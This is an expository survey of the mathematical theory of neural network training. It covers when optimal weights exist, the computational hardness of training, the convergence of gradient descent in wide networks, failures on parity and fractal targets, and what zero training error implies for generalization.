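Lim and colleagues proved that if no weights reach the infimum, every sequence of weights whose error approaches it is unbounded. Zuazua's *The Coercivity Gap in Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) gives a short proof of a stronger result, that the size of the weights tends to infinity. Otherwise the sequence would have a bounded subsequence, and part of that would converge to some weights $\theta_*$. The error depends continuously on the weights, so the error at $\theta_*$ would equal the infimum, contrary to the assumption.

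The converse is false, because weights can diverge even when a minimum exists. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by $t > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $t$ leaves the network's function unchanged, so the network can represent any function it computes with arbitrarily large weights. The same rescaling can reduce the weights in the six-point example by balancing each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. At $k = 10$ the largest weight drops from 21 to about 4.6, but it still grows in proportion to $\sqrt k$ as $k$ increases.

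Large weights make the network sensitive to small changes in its inputs and weights. At $k = 10$ the first output is 2 at the sample input (−2, 0), but it is 4.1 at (−2, 0.1) and 0 at (−2, −0.1). At (1, 1) the first output is the difference of two terms of size 20, so changing the weight of 21 by one percent moves the output by 0.21.

### Three points and a tanh unit

The six-point example uses special labels, but with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, the smallest possible training error can be unreachable for a whole region of labels. Lim and colleagues take the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 2 and 1, and the network $c\tanh(ax+b) + d$, which has one hidden unit.

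As $x$ grows, this function rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant, while the labels go up and then down. Among outputs that never fall, 0, 1.5 and 1.5 have the smallest summed squared error, 0.5. Outputs that never rise have an error of at least 2. With $c = d = 3/4$ and $b = -a/2$, the network's outputs approach 0, 1.5 and 1.5 as $a$ grows, and at $a = 10$ the error is about 0.50007. No choice of parameters gives an error of exactly 0.5, because the second and third outputs differ whenever $a$ and $c$ are nonzero, and otherwise all three outputs are equal.

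The argument still works if the labels change slightly, so when labels are drawn at random, there is a positive probability that no best weights exist. This network can fit the labels exactly if they are in rising or falling order, but the training error has no minimum if the middle label is higher or lower than both of the others. If the three labels are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, no best weights exist with probability 2/3.

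Lim and colleagues could neither find a ReLU network that fails for an open set of labels nor prove that there is none.

### ReLU networks with one output

Le and colleagues showed that for every finite sample and every width, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output has weights that reach the infimum of the training error.

Rescaling the ReLU units gives a short proof. A hidden unit contributes $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)$ to the output, and moving the factor $|v|$ inside the ReLU leaves an output weight of 1 or −1. For a given sample of $n$ points, fix this sign and the set of points where $w\cdot x + b \ge 0$, and require $w\cdot x + b \le 0$ at the others. These conditions are linear inequalities in $w$ and $b$, and under them the unit's $n$ outputs are linear in $w$ and $b$. The unit's possible lists of outputs therefore form a polyhedral cone, a region with finitely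 many flat sides, which is closed. Adding the cones of all the units and the line of constant outputs gives another polyhedral cone. There are only finitely many combinations of signs and on-off patterns, so the network's possible lists of outputs form a finite union of closed sets, which is closed.

With two outputs, each unit has two output weights, and no rescaling can turn both into 1 or −1. The outputs then contain products of adjustable weights, so the pieces no longer have flat sides, and the proof does not apply to the six-point example.

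The theorem of Le and colleagues also covers networks with one output from which some connections are missing, as in networks that engineers prune to save memory. With several outputs, missing connections make failure more common. Suppose that a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, that its second hidden unit does not receive $x_1$, and that its first output does not receive the second hidden unit. The target is to swap the inputs. The first output should be $x_2$, so the first hidden unit must ignore $x_1$. But the second output should be $x_1$, which only the first hidden unit receives. The network can still come close. If the first hidden unit computes $\varepsilon x_1 + x_2$ and the second computes $x_2$, the second output can subtract one from the other and divide by $\varepsilon$, which takes weights of size $1/\varepsilon$. (Large enough biases keep the ReLU units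 on their linear part.)

Le and colleagues trained a network of this kind with 100 inputs and 100 outputs on 100,000 random inputs. Without a penalty on their size, the weights grew throughout training. They also generated random patterns of missing connections between layers of 100 units. When at most a fifth of the connections in each layer remained, most patterns also had some samples for which no weights reach the smallest possible training error.

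### Is there a best network for a whole function?

The question is older for functions than for samples. In 1990 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio asked in *Networks and the Best Approximation Property* whether, among all networks of a given size, one is closest to a given target function. For sigmoid networks with at least two hidden units, the answer is no in general. The reason is the difference quotient from the density proof of Leshno and colleagues. The two-unit network

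$$m\,\bigl[\sigma(x + \tfrac1m) - \sigma(x)\bigr]$$

tends to the derivative $\sigma'(x)$ as $m$ grows, and for the logistic function this is a bell-shaped curve that no network with two logistic units equals.

Philipp Petersen, Mones Raslan and Felix Voigtlaender studied the question systematically in *Topological Properties of the Set of Functions Generated by Neural Networks of Fixed Size* (2021). According to the summary of their results in Martinet and Bungert's *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026), networks of a fixed size do not form a closed set in the uniform distance for most common activation functions, but ReLU networks with one hidden layer do. In the mean-square distance, however, ReLU networks do not form a closed set.

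For the ReLU, the difference quotient is a ramp of slope $m$, which tends to a step from 0 to 1 as $m$ grows. The ramps converge to the step in the mean-square distance but not in the uniform distance, because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. If the target is the step at $x = 1/2$ and the inputs are uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$, a ramp of slope $m$ centred on the jump has a population error of $1/(12m)$. The infimum of the error over networks with two ReLU units is therefore zero, but no such network reaches it because its output is continuous.

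*Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner, 2022) uses this target to show that training can diverge under gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent in which the weights move continuously in the direction of steepest descent. For every width of at least two, there is a threshold such that the weights tend to infinity from any starting point whose population error is below it.

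Any finite sample from the same target does have best weights, by the theorem of Le and colleagues. The ramp only has to fit between the two sample inputs on either side of the jump. With $n$ uniformly drawn inputs, that gap is about $2/n$ long on average, so the slope needed for an exact fit is typically of order $n$, and the best weights grow with the sample size.

For continuous targets, some ReLU network with one hidden layer usually reaches the smallest possible error. *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation* (Dereich and Kassing, 2023) proves this for every width and any number of inputs. The proof assumes one output, a squared error or another strictly convex loss, and inputs whose probability density is continuous and positive exactly on a bounded convex region. *On the existence of minimizers in shallow residual ReLU neural network optimization*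 (Dereich, Jentzen and Kassing, 2023) proves the same for networks that also pass the inputs directly to the output. Both proofs first enlarge the class of networks to include all their limits, some of which jump along a hyperplane. This larger class has a best member. The proofs then show that, when the target is continuous, some ordinary network does at least as well as any function with a jump. This argument does not apply to the step target, which is discontinuous.

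Every hyperplane that passes through the interior of the region's convex hull must contain a point of positive density, but the region itself need not be convex. Martinet and Bungert's paper gives an example that violates this condition. The inputs fall in two separate regions of the plane. The lower region touches a line at two places, and the upper region touches the same line from above, somewhere between them. No other line separates the two regions. The target is 0 on the lower region and 1 on the upper one, so it is continuous wherever inputs occur. Two ReLU units can approximate it with an ever steeper ramp at the line, but no ramp fits it exactly because no strip of positive width separates the regions.

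### Smooth activation functions and polynomial targets

With smooth activation functions, even a simple continuous target can lack a best network. The earlier example

$$\frac{e^{hx} - 2 + e^{-hx}}{h^2} \approx x^2$$

uses two exponential units and a constant. Take the running example's five inputs 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 with their squares as labels. At $h = 0.1$ the training error is about $1.5\times10^{-7}$, and it tends to zero as $h$ shrinks. No weights reach zero. An exact fit would give the difference between $x^2$ and the network at least five zeros, and by Rolle's theorem its third derivative would then have at least two. But the third derivative is a sum of two exponential terms, which has at most one zero unless it vanishes everywhere. If it does, the network is constant and matches $x^2$ at no more than two points.

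In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind for the logistic function, tanh, softplus, GELU and similar activation functions. If the target is a polynomial of degree two or more and the network is large enough, the infimum of the training error is zero, but no weights reach it once the sample is also large enough. For a quadratic target with one input and one output, two hidden units are enough. Along any line, such a network grows at most in proportion to the distance, so it cannot equal the target everywhere. The number of points at which the two agree has a limit that depends on the architecture and not on the weights, so on a larger sample they must differ at some point.

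This is consistent with the exact-fitting results, because there the network is chosen after the sample. A wide enough network can fit any given sample exactly, even though no given network can exactly fit a large enough sample of the polynomial.

Kranz and colleagues also proved that gradient flow with these activation functions either converges to a point where the gradient is zero or diverges to infinity. For the polynomial targets, it diverges whenever the error falls below some threshold, and the error then tends to zero. The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent with finite steps or the ReLU.

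### More than one hidden layer

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender conjectured that deeper ReLU networks are closed in the uniform distance too. Martinet and Bungert disproved this in November 2026 for networks with at least two inputs and hidden layers of four and six units. Anthropic's AI model Claude found the original counterexample, which Martinet and Bungert then refined.

In the limit function, four first-layer units switch on or off at the vertical lines $x_1 = 1, 2, 3, 4$, and the second layer also needs the value of $x_2$. The approximating networks obtain it by tilting the lines slightly. For $x_1 > 5/2$ and a small number $\eta$,

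$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 + 2\eta x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2 + \eta x_2) = 1 + \eta x_2,$$

and second-layer weights of order $1/\eta$ turn this into $x_2$. The other two units do the same on the left half. The uniform error shrinks in proportion to $\eta$.

The limit function itself needs a fifth unit in the first layer. With two inputs, it has twelve points where three creases meet, three on each of the four vertical lines. A network with two hidden layers can have such a point only on a line where a first-layer unit switches. Martinet and Bungert placed the twelve points so that no other line contains more than two of them, so four first-layer units can cover them all only by switching on the four vertical lines. The network would then not depend on $x_2$, but the limit function does.

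This counterexample concerns errors over a whole region. Martinet and Bungert leave open whether deep ReLU networks always have weights that minimize the training error on a finite sample.

### Growing weights, penalties and early stopping

In the experiments of Kranz and colleagues, the weights grew as the training error fell. They trained small networks with three hidden layers on polynomials of one, two and four inputs, and larger networks on two differential equations and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The polynomial runs match the theorem. The MNIST runs are weaker evidence because they used the cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its output layer lowers this loss further, so the loss has no minimum, whatever the activation function.

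Adding a penalty on the weights, or weight decay, guarantees a minimum even when the training error alone has none. The quantity minimised is then the summed squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, where $\lambda > 0$. With all weights zero, this total is $Q$, the sum of the squared labels. Any weights whose squares sum to more than $Q/\lambda$ give a larger total, so the search can be limited to a closed, bounded region, where a continuous function has a minimum.

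The penalty also raises the error. In the six-point example, rescaling the weights $\theta_k$ to minimise the sum of their squares brings that sum to about $8k$, so the penalised total is about $5/k^2 + 8\lambda k$. Within this family, the best $k$ is about 10.8 for $\lambda = 0.001$, with an error of 0.043, and about 108 for $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, with an error of 0.00043. Le and colleagues found the same trade-off in their network with missing connections, where the penalty stopped the weights from growing but training without it reached a lower error.

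If the original problem has a minimum, the penalised weights stay bounded as $\lambda$ goes to zero and approach the best weights with the smallest sum of squares. If it has no minimum, they grow without limit, because their error still tends to the infimum. Martinet and Bungert proved that a minimum exists for ReLU networks with one hidden layer when the error also includes the function's slopes.

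Stopping training early also keeps the weights finite. But when the error has no minimum, stopping later can always give a lower error with larger weights. In the six-point example, stopping at $k = 10$ gives a summed squared error of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.0005 requires continuing to $k = 100$.

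## Does training find a network that fits?

Weights that fit a sample may exist without the training algorithm ever reaching them. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It starts from random weights $\theta$, computes the gradient of the training error, which is the list of its derivatives with respect to each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest:

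$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \hat R(\theta).$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size. For a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, write $r_i = y_i - N(x_i)$ for the remaining error at point $i$, and call unit $j$ active at $x_i$ if $w_jx_i + b_j > 0$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \hat R}{\partial v_j} = -\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_jx_i+b_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \hat R}{\partial w_j} = -\frac2n\sum_{i\,:\,j\text{ active at }x_i} r_i\,v_j\,x_i,$$

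and the derivative for $b_j$ is the same as for $w_j$ without the factor $x_i$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen points at each step. Adam, a popular variant, also adapts the step size for each weight.

If a unit is inactive at every sample input, all its derivatives are zero, so gradient descent never changes its weights. Suppose a network with three hidden units is trained on the five points of the sine wave, and all ten weights are initially drawn from the standard normal distribution. A unit is inactive at all five inputs if $b_j$ and $w_j + b_j$ are both negative, which has probability 3/8. The three-unit zigzag fits the points exactly, but no network with only two active units does. Gradient descent can therefore reach zero training error only if each unit is initially active for at least one sample input, which happens in $(5/8)^3$,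 or about 24 percent, of starts. In about 5 percent of starts all three units are inactive at every sample input, so the network's output is constant across the sample and its training error cannot fall below 0.4.

### Finding the best weights is NP-hard

Other algorithms can avoid inactive units, but probably no efficient algorithm finds the best weights for every sample. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose number of steps is at most some power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for a whole class of problems that includes many scheduling and routing tasks. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

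Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1989 that training is NP-hard for a network in which two threshold units feed a third. Their proof covers only threshold activations, as *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) points out. Goel, Klivans and colleagues found it unclear how the ReLU case would follow, although some later papers cite the 1989 proof for it. In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020), Goel and colleagues proved separately that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU unit is NP-hard. Even coming within a certain factor of the minimum is NP-hard, and that factor grows with the size of the problem.

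The hard part is choosing the inputs at which the unit is off. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) shows this with the set cover problem, which asks whether $k$ sets from a given list together contain every element. The proof turns the list into a training sample for a ReLU unit with one weight per set and two auxiliary weights. The sample keeps one auxiliary weight close to 1 and the other close to a tiny number $\varepsilon$.

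- Each set has a point with label $\varepsilon$. The unit fits it if the set's weight is 0. A weight of −1 selects the set, but it switches the unit off at this point and adds $\varepsilon^2$ to the summed squared error.
- Each element has a point with label 0. The unit fits it only if the weights of the sets that contain the element add up to about −1 or less, so at least one of those sets has to be selected.

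So the error can be as low as $k\varepsilon^2$ exactly when $k$ sets are enough to cover all the elements. *An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network* (2018) reaches the same conclusion from a different NP-hard problem, subset sum.

These proofs rely on samples that the unit cannot fit exactly. If a single ReLU unit can fit the sample, finding its weights is easy, because the conditions $w\cdot x_i = y_i$ for positive labels and $w\cdot x_i \le 0$ for zero labels are linear. With two or more units, Goel and colleagues proved that finding the weights is NP-hard even if an exact fit exists. The hardness comes from requiring a small network, since a much wider one can be fitted exactly with a few arithmetic operations by solving the triangular system from the construction with one bias before each point.

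The proofs also need the number of inputs $d$ to grow. A hyperplane can split $n$ points in at most about $n^d$ ways, and finding the best weights of a ReLU unit for a given split is an easy convex problem. For fixed $d$, an algorithm can therefore try all the splits. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) proves that this approach is close to the best possible. The exponent of $n$ must grow at least in proportion to $d$ for any algorithm, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, is false.

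Approximate solutions are easier to find than exact ones. When the weights and labels are bounded, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes within any fixed $\varepsilon$ of the lowest mean squared error in polynomial time, although its running time grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

For general networks, *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proves that training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class of problems, called ∃ℝ, contains NP, and researchers believe it is larger. An easier case is a fully connected network with one hidden ReLU layer and one ReLU output, for which deciding whether an exact fit exists is in NP.

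### Why very wide networks reach zero error

These results all concern the worst case, but in practice gradient descent often reaches zero training error. This is easy to explain when the hidden layer has $n$ units, its output matrix $A$ on the sample is invertible, and only the output weights change. The training error is then a quadratic function of those weights with minimum zero, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to that minimum.

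Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved convergence for training the hidden layer, which is not a quadratic problem. Their network is

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x),$$

where each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 at random and stays fixed, and the $w_j$ start as standard normal vectors. (They also extend the argument to training both layers.) Instead of following the weights, they follow the network's outputs $u_i = N(x_i)$ on the sample. Under gradient flow on half the summed squared error, the outputs obey

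$$\frac{du}{dt} = H(t)\,(y - u), \qquad H_{ij}(t) = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{m}\times(\text{number of units active at both } x_i \text{ and } x_j).$$

The entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much an error at $x_j$ changes the output at $x_i$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above some positive number, every step reduces the error by at least a fixed proportion, so the error shrinks exponentially to zero.

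At the start of training, a wide network's $H$ is close to its average over random weights. For inputs of length one, the $(i,j)$ entry of that average is $x_i\cdot x_j\,(\pi - \varphi_{ij})/(2\pi)$, where $\varphi_{ij}$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_j$. The averaged matrix's smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_0$, is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For two inputs at right angles $\lambda_0$ is 1/2, but at an angle of 0.1 radians it is about 0.018, so similar inputs slow training.

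It remains to show that $H$ hardly changes during training. Because of the factor $1/\sqrt m$, each unit has little influence on the output and needs to move only a little. While the error shrinks exponentially, no $w_j$ moves further than a distance of order $n/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$. The matrix changes only when a unit switches on or off at a sample input, and only units that started close to the switching point can do so. With crude bounds on all $n^2$ entries, a distance of order $\lambda_0/n^2$ is safe. Setting $n/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$ below this gives

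$$m \gtrsim \frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4}$$

for a fixed probability of failure. If the width satisfies this, the squared distance between outputs and labels is at most $e^{-\lambda_0t}$ times its starting value at every time $t$, whatever the labels are.

Jacot and colleagues had shown a limiting version of this in 2018. For smooth activation functions, as all layers become infinitely wide, the matrix converges to a fixed limit that does not change during training. They called this limit the neural tangent kernel. Training then amounts to a kernel method that uses it.

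### How many units are enough?

For 1,000 training points, $n^6$ is $10^{18}$ units. Later proofs require much smaller networks. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed in 2020 that more than $n^2$ weights are enough, which is about a million for 1,000 points. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) lowered the number to order $n$, up to logarithmic factors, for deep networks with smooth activation functions, suitable random inputs and suitable starting weights. This is close to the minimum, since fitting arbitrary real labels takes at least $n$ weights.

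These proofs still rely on the kernel staying almost constant. In this "lazy" regime the hidden units barely change, so the network learns no new features of the data. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) describe the regime as "now understood to be unrepresentative of practice" in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*.

Recent work instead follows the hidden units as they move, but it requires strong assumptions about the data. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and $n$ inputs that are nearly at right angles to each other. At the start, each unit has probability 1/4 of being active at a given point and having an output weight of the right sign, so the chance that none of $m$ units meets both conditions is $(3/4)^m$. With $4\ln(n/\delta)$ units, every point has such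 a unit with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because the inputs hardly interact, each point then keeps at least one active unit throughout training, and the error falls to zero. When the inputs are similar, the units can all turn toward the same direction early in training and leave some points unfitted.

Random inputs are close enough to perpendicular to each other if their dimension $d$ is at least of order $n^2$. For 1,000 points and a failure probability of 1 percent, the theorem requires only 93 units but roughly a million input dimensions. Each unit's output weight must also start at least as large as the length of its vector of input weights, which PyTorch's default settings do not ensure.

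Town and colleagues describe the whole course of training when the inputs are exactly at right angles to one another and the starting weights are tiny. The error stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly. At each drop, one unit grows from almost nothing and fits all the remaining points at which it is active and has the right sign. In a test with six units and 64 points, the drops came at the times their algorithm had predicted without training the network. A long plateau therefore doesn't show that training is stuck. They write that a theory for general data is still out of reach, even for one hidden layer.

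Two other results relax different assumptions. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent, started from a common choice of weights, trains both layers of a network with two ReLU units to reproduce a linear function of $d$ inputs. The sample size is proportional to $d$. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) covers many architectures without requiring the lazy regime, under a condition that holds, for example, if one block near the output is wider than the number of training points times the dimension $d$ of the data. It guarantees only that training ends near a point where the gradient is zero. Points where the gradient is exactly zero are global minima unless they lie in an exceptional set.

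### Proofs that SGD and Adam miss the minimum

Inactive units also lead to general theorems about training failure. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves that, with positive probability, the population error never approaches its infimum under SGD, Adam and many related algorithms, whatever the step sizes. The result covers fully connected networks of any fixed size, with the ReLU or another activation function that is constant on some interval. It assumes only that the average output depends on the input.

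In the proof, a whole hidden layer starts out inactive. The network then gives the same output for every input, and the gradient is zero for all weights up to that layer, so training never makes the output depend on the input. Some other network of the same size does better than any constant function.

The theorem does not specify how large the probability is, and the three authors call the conclusion rather weak. In the example with one input and standard normal weights, the probability that the whole layer is inactive is 5 percent for three units and 0.0055 percent for ten. Each additional layer can also fail in this way, so at a fixed width the probability of failure tends to 1 as the number of layers grows.

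*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves a stronger result for ReLU networks. As the network grows, the probability that SGD, Adam or a similar algorithm reaches the infimum of the training error tends to zero. Three inactive units in the first hidden layer are enough to prevent it, because a network with three fewer working units has a strictly higher infimum. In the example with one input, a layer of 50 units has fewer than three inactive units in only about three of every 100 million starts.

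This is consistent with the result of Du and colleagues, because the theorem assumes that the infimum of the training error is positive. If all inputs are distinct, that means the network is too small to fit the sample exactly. Du and colleagues assume a network with more units than an exact fit requires.

The theorem also gives no lower bound on the gap between the error reached and the infimum, so training may still succeed by getting close to the infimum. In the one-input example, about 375 of the 1,000 units start out inactive, so training can do no better than the best network with about 625 units, which may be almost as good as the best with 1,000. Inactive units are also much rarer at the start when there are many inputs, because a unit is inactive on the whole unit cube only if its negative bias outweighs the sum of its positive weights.

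Units can also become inactive later. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) reports training a four-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for ten million steps. With Adam's default settings, the error became unstable, and then more and more units became inactive on the entire sample. With AMSGrad, a modified version of Adam, the number of inactive units stayed stable.

### Parity functions

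Gradient training fails on some targets even when the network has plenty of units and can express the target exactly. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) tested this with parity functions. Each input is a random list of $d$ zeros and ones. The label is 1 if the number of ones in a fixed subset of positions is even, and −1 if it is odd. The subset is chosen at random, and training has to find it.

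The experiment used one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - yN(x))$, which penalises outputs that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. Such a network can express every parity function, because the inputs in the subset add up to a whole number from 0 to $d$, and a zigzag with at most $d$ kinks passes through the alternating labels. But the accuracy after a given number of training steps fell as $d$ increased, and at around $d = 30$ it did not rise above chance in any reasonable time.

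This happens because the gradient contains almost no information about the subset. For the squared loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target $h$ is the average of $h(x)\,\nabla N(x)$ over all inputs, where $\nabla N(x)$ lists the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. Any two different parity functions are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero. By the projection argument used in Barron's lower bound, the squared lengths of these averages for all $2^d$ parity functions add up to at most $G^2$, the mean squared length of $\nabla N(x)$. The expected squared length for a random parity function is then at most $G^2/2^d$. At $d = 30$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically shorter than $G/32{,}000$. The bound holds for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network does not help.

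About $d$ examples usually contain enough information to find the subset by solving linear equations modulo 2. By the theorem of Du and colleagues, a very wide network can also fit any finite sample of parity labels exactly without learning the parity function.

A small signal in the gradient does not by itself prove that training fails. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from exact gradients on a list of random inputs, and suggests that carefully chosen starting weights would allow gradient descent to learn parities in polynomial time. The small-gradient argument also concerns a randomly chosen subset, so it leaves open whether one particular parity function, such as the parity of all $d$ inputs, is hard to learn. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed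 Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent with small random perturbations fails on every fixed parity function whose subset is large enough. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the inputs.

In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network $k$ images of 28 by 28 pixels, each containing one straight line. The label depended on whether the number of lines sloping in a given direction was even or odd. When they trained the network on this label alone for 20,000 steps, it made no progress for larger $k$. When they also trained it on the slope of each line, it did much better after only 2,500 steps.

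### Fractal targets

Telgarsky's sawtooth shows that deep networks can express functions that shallow ones cannot, but it does not show that training finds those functions. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) examined this question for fractals in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*. They start with a cube in $d$ dimensions and replace it with $r$ smaller, separate copies of itself, then do the same to each copy, for $n$ rounds in total. The network has to tell points inside the resulting set $K_n$ from points outside it.

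A ReLU network of width $5dr$ and depth $2n+1$ classifies every point correctly except in a thin margin that contains no examples. As in the sawtooth network, each block of layers folds the copies on top of one another, so the next block can process them all at once. For a fractal in the plane ($d=2$) with four copies per round ($r=4$) and five rounds ($n=5$), the network has width 40 and depth 11. A network of depth $t$ needs a width of at least $\frac de\,r^{n/(td)}$, which grows exponentially with $n$ if the depth stays fixed.

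Whether training finds the deep network depends on where the points outside the set lie. When most lie outside $K_1$, the coarse first stage of the fractal, a shallow network already classifies most examples correctly. When most lie in the small gaps that open up only in the last rounds, shallow networks do badly, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that gradient training of a deep network is also likely to fail. In their experiments with SGD on such fractals, the balance between coarse and fine examples determined whether extra depth improved the results.

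In "Is Deeper Better Only When Shallow Is Good?", Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that gradient training cannot learn a distribution with a network of any depth if shallow networks cannot approximate that distribution. They note that on real data, deeper networks usually do better but shallower ones already do well, which is consistent with the conjecture.

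## What does zero training error say about new inputs?

Suppose training succeeds and the network fits every sample point exactly. Its error at other inputs can still be as large as one likes. Take the three-unit zigzag $Z$, which fits the five points of the sine wave, and add three more ReLU units:

$$B(x) = 160\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac1{16}) - 320\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac18) + 160\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac3{16}).$$

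Together they form a triangular bump that rises from 0 at $x = 1/16$ to 10 at $x = 1/8$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 3/16$. None of the five sample inputs lies under the bump, so the training error of $Z + B$ is still zero. The population error rises from about 0.023 to about 3.94.

For a bump of height $H$ in the same place, the population error is about

$$0.023 - 0.025H + \frac{H^2}{24},$$

which is 414 at $H = 100$ and has no upper limit. A bump of height 0.3 lowers the error slightly, to 0.019, because the zigzag runs below the sine there. All these networks have a training error of zero, so the training error gives no reason to prefer one to another.

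A network that fits a larger sample exactly can still have arbitrarily large errors between the training inputs. In a gap of length $g$ between neighbouring inputs, a bump of height $H$ adds roughly $H^2g/3$ to the population error. With a million evenly spaced inputs, a bump of height 10,000 adds about 33. Trained networks usually avoid such bumps because of the algorithm and the data, since the training error is the same with or without them.

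### The no-free-lunch theorem

The same problem affects every learning algorithm, including those that don't use networks. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If there are finitely many inputs and the target is equally likely to be any function from the inputs to $k$ labels, then for every algorithm and every sample, the expected share of wrong predictions at inputs outside the sample is $1 - 1/k$, the same as for random guessing.

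The proof is an averaging argument. Take eight inputs, two labels and a sample that covers five of the inputs. Eight targets agree with the sample, one for each way of labelling the other three inputs. The algorithm receives the same sample in all eight cases, so it makes the same three predictions. At each of the three inputs, four of the eight targets have each label, so the prediction there is wrong for four targets. Over all eight targets, 12 of the 24 predictions are wrong, whatever the algorithm predicts. With $k$ labels, each prediction is right for a fraction $1/k$ of the targets.

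A similar average works for squared error. The targets $\sin(2\pi x) + 10\sin(4\pi x)$ and $\sin(2\pi x) - 10\sin(4\pi x)$ agree at the five sample inputs, so an algorithm returns the same function $N$ for both. The average of its two squared errors at $x$ is

$$\bigl(N(x) - \sin(2\pi x)\bigr)^2 + 100\sin^2(4\pi x),$$

and the second term alone integrates to 50. On at least one of the two targets, the population error is therefore 50 or more.

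The no free lunch theorem that goes back to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer averages over targets, but Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give a version without the average. Their version states that for every learning algorithm, there is a task on which that algorithm probably does badly but another does perfectly. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues distinguish the two theorems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023).

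The averaging version assumes that all targets are equally likely, which is not true of real problems. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. Goldblum and colleagues tested the assumption by compressing labels. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, encoded one by one, take about 166,000 bits. If the labels were uniformly random, the chance of saving $k$ bits would be at most $2^{1-k}$, so even a 100-bit saving would practically never happen. Using trained convolutional networks as part of the code, they saved much more than that. They conclude that real data sets share enough structure for one flexible method to do well on many of them.

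Even when the target has structure, a rule that fits an unrepresentative sample can fail on new inputs. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, the inputs are the 16 four-digit binary strings and the label is the first digit. If the sample consists of the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits it is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. The chance that eight different strings picked at random all start with the same digit is about 1 in 6,400.

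### Noisy outputs

When the outputs are noisy, a perfect fit also reproduces the noise. Write $f_0(x)$ for the average output at input $x$, called the conditional mean. For every network $N$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - N(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f_0(X))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_0(X) - N(X))^2\bigr].$$

This follows from writing $Y - N(X)$ as $(Y - f_0(X)) + (f_0(X) - N(X))$ and expanding the square. The cross term averages to zero because, at any fixed input, the first bracket averages to zero and the second is constant.

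The first term on the right is the noise level, which no network can change. *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning* (Wu and Yang, 2026) identifies the second term as the one that universal approximation theorems cover, since a wide enough network can make it arbitrarily small. The infimum of the population error over all widths is therefore the noise level, whereas the infimum of the training error is zero if the sample inputs are distinct. When the outputs are noisy, these infima differ, and a network can get its training error below the noise level only by fitting part of the noise.

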